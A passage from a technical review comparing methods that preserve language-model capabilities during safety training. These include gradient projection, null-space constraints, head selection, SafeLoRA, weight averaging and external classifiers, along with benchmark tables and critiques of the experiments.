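Safety training can apply this projection to the safety gradient alone. In the example, the update would then be along s′ = (0, 8). Performance would stay the same, and safety would rise by 80 percent of the most that a step of that length could add. The earlier formula, B√(1 − τ), gives the same result with τ = 0.36.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply this idea to language models with a method called OGPSA. (SAVeR², from the previous section, is from a different paper whose first author is also named Sun.) They collect up to 200 examples of each ability they want to protect and calculate the gradient of the model's loss on each set. From these gradients they build perpendicular directions, leaving out any gradient that nearly duplicates the others. At every training step, they subtract the part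 of the safety gradient that lies along these directions. They recalculate the directions every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the type of training, because the gradients change as the model does.

The OGPSA paper proves that the projected step improves safety fastest among all steps that leave the sampled losses unchanged to first order. The proof doesn't cover curvature. If the model is already at its performance peak, the gradients on the sample data are zero apart from noise, so the projection has nothing useful to subtract and curvature causes the whole drop in performance. OGPSA also removes the shared part of the gradients when the objectives agree. At a cosine of 0.6, training for safety alone would raise performance by 0.6B, and the projection would eliminate this gain and a fifth of the safety gain.

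The sample data largely determines which abilities a model keeps. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. SimpleQA tests factual recall, HHH tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Training | SimpleQA | HHH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
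| None | 3.3% | 88.8% | 64.3% |
| DPO | 1.6% | 87.5% | 63.2% |
| DPO, protecting helpfulness | 1.9% | 88.7% | 62.5% |
| DPO, protecting truthfulness | 3.2% | 87.5% | 61.7% |
| DPO, protecting both | 3.4% | 90.7% | 63.4% |
| DPO, protecting both with directions never updated | 1.5% | 89.0% | 60.8% |

Protecting helpfulness did little for factual recall, and protecting truthfulness did nothing for HHH. When the researchers calculated the directions only once, factual recall was no longer protected. In a separate run with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, accuracy on language tasks with deliberately misleading wording fell from 77.6 to 69.5 percent. OGPSA didn't protect this ability, since accuracy with it still fell to 69.7 percent.

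For supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA increases the average gain over the original model from 34.0 to 42.7 percent for Qwen and from 19.7 to 33.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The average gain is the mean of the relative changes on ten benchmarks, so it depends heavily on SimpleQA, where the scores are very low. For Qwen, the higher SimpleQA score with OGPSA (3.0 instead of 0.5 percent) accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement. The researchers advise readers to look at the individual scores.

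The instruction-following results are more informative. Qwen scored 64.3 percent on IFEval before safety training, 51.9 percent after ordinary safety training and 64.0 percent with OGPSA. For Llama, the figures were 67.3, 43.3 and 57.7 percent. Llama was also less safe with OGPSA than with ordinary training, scoring 45.8 rather than 59.4 percent on one test of harmful requests.

OGPSA increased the time for supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Training with 10,000 general examples mixed in took over four hours and weakened the safety training considerably. But the main comparison includes only one such mixture, so it doesn't show that projection beats a weighted sum with a well-chosen λ.

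### Leaving a layer's outputs unchanged

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) protect each layer's outputs instead of a loss. They run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code through the original model and record the inputs to each weight matrix. They then find the directions that these inputs hardly use, called the null space, and let safety training change the matrix's response only along those directions.

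For example, suppose a layer has two inputs that are always equal on general text, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2), so the direction (1, −1) is unused. If the safety gradient for one output is (3, 1), its projection onto the unused direction is (1, −1). Adding this projection to the weights changes the output by 1 − 1 = 0 for the input (1, 1), but by 2 for the input (2, 0), which might come from a harmful request.

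If every matrix gives the same outputs as before on the sampled text, each later layer receives the same inputs, and the model's answers on that text don't change. Unlike OGPSA's guarantee, this one holds for steps of any size. In practice, thousands of recorded inputs use every direction at least slightly, so the researchers treat directions used less than a small threshold as unused, which makes the protection approximate. The proof covers only the sampled text.

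They combined the projection with reinforcement learning and dropped the usual KL penalty. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful answers fell from 41.9 to 19.5 percent on SORRY-Bench and from 13.8 to 0.5 percent on HarmBench. Its accuracy stayed at 71.7 percent on the MMLU knowledge benchmark and went from 74.8 to 75.1 percent on the MATH benchmark. Llama 3 8B lost 2.9 points on an instruction-following test and at most 0.7 points on the other six capability tests. Without the projection, training with the same algorithm removed much of the model's general ability or, with a KL penalty, much of the safety gain.

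A training method can preserve a model's score and still miss a gain that another method achieves. BFPO, a competing method that trains on a mixture of safety and general data, raised Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 75.4 to 78.3 percent. The null-space method reached 76.4 percent, but it had no performance objective, so one wouldn't expect it to improve accuracy much.

Developers also can't protect everything at once. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, the model kept more of its general abilities but became less safe, because a larger sample leaves fewer unused directions. Their sample didn't specifically include the harmless questions that most resemble harmful requests, such as the parent's question about household medicines, and none of the 14 benchmarks tests for unnecessary refusals.

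### Training only part of the model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, adding their product to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* reports that LoRA training on safety data alone made models safer with little loss of general performance.

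Other experiments suggest that a low rank isn't enough to preserve performance. In Sun and colleagues' tests, LoRA reduced Llama's loss of instruction following after DPO. But after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, LoRA lowered Llama's MMLU score from 71.1 to 61.2 percent, while training all the weights lowered it only to 69.0 percent. The LoRA model's IFEval score fell to 16.8 percent. LoRA scored better than training all the weights on two of the four safety tests and worse on the other two, so the larger loss didn't come with a clear gain in safety. The rank limits how many directions a matrix can change in, but not how far it moves or whether it moves in directions that matter for performance.

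Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, choose which attention heads to change. For each head, they calculate the cosine between the gradient on 500 harmful prompts and the gradient on 500 MMLU questions, and convert it to a conflict score, (1 − cosine)/2. They also switch off each head and measure how much the model's accuracy and refusal rate change. They rank the heads by each of these changes, then multiply each head's conflict score by e raised to the difference between its two percentile ranks.

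A head with a cosine of −0.2 that ranks at the 90th percentile for accuracy and the 30th for refusals scores 0.6 × e^0.6, or 1.09. If the cosine were 0.2 and the ranks were reversed, the score would be 0.22. The researchers then train only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores. The table compares this choice with others. All the runs used LoRA on one type of weight in the attention heads. Safety is the average rate at which the model resisted three sets of harmful prompts.

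| Heads trained | Llama MMLU | Llama safety | Qwen MMLU | Qwen safety | Mistral MMLU | Mistral safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 57.3% | 47.0% | 50.1% |
| All | 46.3% | 90.6% | 67.8% | 88.7% | 38.5% | 73.0% |
| Random quarter | 52.6% | 94.4% | 67.4% | 78.6% | 43.4% | 66.1% |
| Quarter with most conflict | 48.5% | 91.8% | 65.7% | 77.3% | 27.8% | 70.2% |
| Quarter with least conflict | 55.7% | 92.6% | 68.3% | 81.5% | 47.6% | 65.1% |

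In all three models, training the heads with the least conflict preserved more of the MMLU score than training those with the most conflict. But for Llama, training a random quarter of the heads gave two-thirds of the improvement over training all of them, so much of the benefit came from training fewer heads. For Qwen and Mistral, training only the selected heads gave safety scores 7 to 8 points lower than training all the heads.

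The researchers used MMLU questions both to choose the heads and to test the result. Training only the selected heads also preserved more performance on GSM8K, where Llama scored 87.4 percent originally, 20.8 percent after training all heads and 77.2 percent after training the selected ones. A sample answer suggests that the score may have fallen partly because the model with all heads trained stopped showing its working. When asked for the total number of frogs in two lakes, it gave only a wrong number, while the model with selected heads trained calculated the answer step by step.

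Cai and colleagues also tried PCGrad on all the heads. Llama then scored 57.9 percent on MMLU and 89.8 percent on safety, keeping more knowledge than it did with head selection alone. However, unlike the ordinary runs, PCGrad used gradients from the 500 MMLU questions throughout training. A fairer test would have added the same questions to a weighted sum.

### Steering task training towards safety

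SafeLoRA aims to keep a safe model safe when a developer trains it on a new task. It subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's weights and treats the difference as the safety subspace. After training, it compares each LoRA update with its projection onto this subspace. If the two aren't similar enough, it replaces the update with the projection.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeLoRA on four models. Ordinary LoRA starts from the same model but has no safety restriction, so the accuracy gap between the two is close to a direct measure of the gain that the restriction prevents. Each cell in the table gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers. The last two columns show the safest and the most accurate SafeLoRA versions.

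| Model and task | Before training | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, science | 26.1%, 9.4% | 55.4%, 10.8% | 46.3%, 6.0% | 47.4%, 8.3% |
| Llama 8B, science | 48.1%, 5.1% | 74.1%, 3.6% | 67.7%, 3.3% | 69.9%, 6.7% |
| Qwen 8B, science | 23.7%, 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% | 75.9%, 9.7% |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 57.7%, 27.0% | 72.8%, 8.5% | 78.1%, 6.6% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
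| Qwen 8B, GSM8K | 44.4%, 6.8% | 76.8%, 7.0% | 71.0%, 5.1% | 81.6%, 5.9% |

In the three science runs shown, SafeLoRA kept most of the accuracy gained from task training but lost about 2 to 10 points of it. For Qwen 8B, it also increased the share of harmful answers. On GSM8K, it improved both the accuracy and the safety of the Qwen models, though for the 8B model only in some versions.

These mixed results fit the earlier finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that the difference between base and aligned weights contains general learning as well as safety. Projecting onto this difference can remove useful changes and keep harmful ones. It can also limit training in general, which might help when ordinary LoRA overfits.

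Some of the apparent safety gains on other tasks may be due to mistakes by the safety judge. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen 4B often replied to harmful prompts with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. SafeLoRA lowered the share of replies judged harmful in this case from 48.7 to 4.5 percent, partly because the model wrote normal sentences again.

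### Averaging the weights before and after alignment

Averaging the aligned model's weights with the original model's requires no further training. Developers multiply the aligned weights by a fraction t and the original weights by 1 − t, then add the results. Testing several values of t takes little compute. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2024) found that averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than many competing methods.

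Young describes averaging as tracing a straight line inside the frontier, which is correct for linear scores and a round budget. Suppose the cosine is −0.6 and training for safety alone lowers performance by 0.6B and raises safety by B. An equal average of the original and safety-trained models loses 0.3B of performance and gains 0.5B of safety, while the frontier allows a safety gain of 0.94B for the same loss. Averaging here has the same effect as stopping the training halfway. The averaged model is half as far from the original as the safety-trained model is, and no step of that length could have raised safety by more than 0.5B.

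The claim doesn't hold if performance starts at a peak. The best step for a safety weight λ is then λH⁻¹g, where H is the curvature and g the safety gradient, and half of that step is the best step for a weight of λ/2. If the aligned model is on the frontier, its averages with the original model are too, so developers can lower λ by averaging instead of training again. An equal average keeps half of the safety gain and a quarter of the performance loss.

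Sun and colleagues' results for averaged models make it possible to check this. The table shows how much of the safety gain (on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests) and of the loss in instruction following remained after averaging. The last column shows how much of the loss would remain if it grew with the square of the safety gain.

| Model and training | Safety gain kept | Loss remaining | Loss remaining if quadratic |
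|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 51% | 33% | 26% |
| Llama, DPO | 40% | 15% | 16% |
| Llama, both | 62% | 22% | 38% |
| Qwen, supervised | 48% | 37% | 23% |
| Qwen, DPO | 28% | over 100% | 8% |
| Qwen, both | 56% | 31% | 32% |

If the gain and the loss both changed linearly, the first two columns would be equal. In five of the six cases, averaging kept a larger share of the gain than of the loss, and in four of those five the loss was closer to the quadratic prediction than to the linear one. Qwen after DPO fits neither pattern, but training had lowered its instruction following by only 1.1 points, so a small error changes the percentage a lot.

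Hu, Minixhofer and Collier averaged the models from before and after alignment, and found averages that were more accurate than either model and recovered much of the lost calibration. This could not happen if accuracy changed linearly from one model to the other, but it can if alignment training moves the model past a peak in accuracy that lies between the two.

The main weakness of averaging is that it shortens the step without changing its direction. For Qwen after supervised fine-tuning, the averaged model kept 48 percent of the safety gain and 37 percent of the loss. OGPSA kept 93 percent of the gain and only 18 percent of the loss, so a better direction was available. For Llama, OGPSA kept 94 percent of the gain but 69 percent of the loss, so neither method was better on both measures.

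### Leaving safety to a second model

Developers can also train the main model for performance and have a separate classifier read requests, answers or both and block whatever it scores as dangerous. Safety training then changes only the classifier's weights, so it can't damage the main model's medical knowledge or arithmetic.

Unnecessary refusals still occur, but now the classifier makes them. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95 percent of these but also blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about nine in ten blocked requests are harmless. Raising the threshold for blocking would let more harmless requests through, but also more harmful ones. Developers have to balance these two errors, much as they do when they choose λ to train a single model.

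A classifier can also make unexpected mistakes. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, the judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled single-letter replies unsafe. Meta built this model to detect unsafe content, but if it had been used as a filter, it would have blocked many useless but harmless replies.

The second model adds computation to every request, while safety training requires computation only once. The computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Niu and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard to score answers during training. If that classifier also read every request and answer after deployment, it would more than double the total computation for an 8-billion-parameter model, but add only about 3 percent for a 400-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues object to external guards because they slow responses and complicate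 the system. A filter on answers may have to wait for the whole answer before the user can see any of it.

Filtering can't do everything that safety training does. A classifier can block an answer about paracetamol, but it can't rewrite the answer to give a worried parent the useful part. The main model can still give the dangerous answer, so the protection fails if someone gets around the filter or obtains the weights.

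### The same frontier or a better one

PCGrad and averaging mostly select a different point on the model's existing frontier. So does COVER, which raises an objective's weight when its covariance is low. This can still be valuable, because safety training without performance data often ends at a poor point on the frontier or inside it. OGPSA and the null-space method use sample data to avoid such points, but they can't reach any model that an ideal optimiser with the right objectives couldn't. Training only some heads makes fewer models reachable, so any improvement must come from guiding an imperfect training process to a better result.

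These methods look best against weak baselines for the same reason. Kurin and colleagues argue that many specialised methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which standard techniques can do with less computation. Xin and colleagues found that the choice of which learning rates to try could affect results more than the random seed. When they tried only three widely spaced learning rates, the spread in the best result was 6 to 7 times the spread from repeating one setting with different seeds. The null-space and head-selection experiments each average three runs, which doesn't account for error from the choice of learning rates.

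Adding capacity can improve the whole frontier. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, calculating a separate gradient for each task cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. When they used a similar amount of computation to train a deeper network with fixed task weights, the larger model did better at every balance between French and Chinese. A separate safety classifier also adds capacity, but only for recognising danger.

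New information can also improve the trade-off between performance and safety. For example, the prompt might reliably state that a question comes from hospital staff. Without that statement, the model can't answer a nurse and a patient differently when they ask the same question in the same words, whatever projection, average or choice of heads is used.
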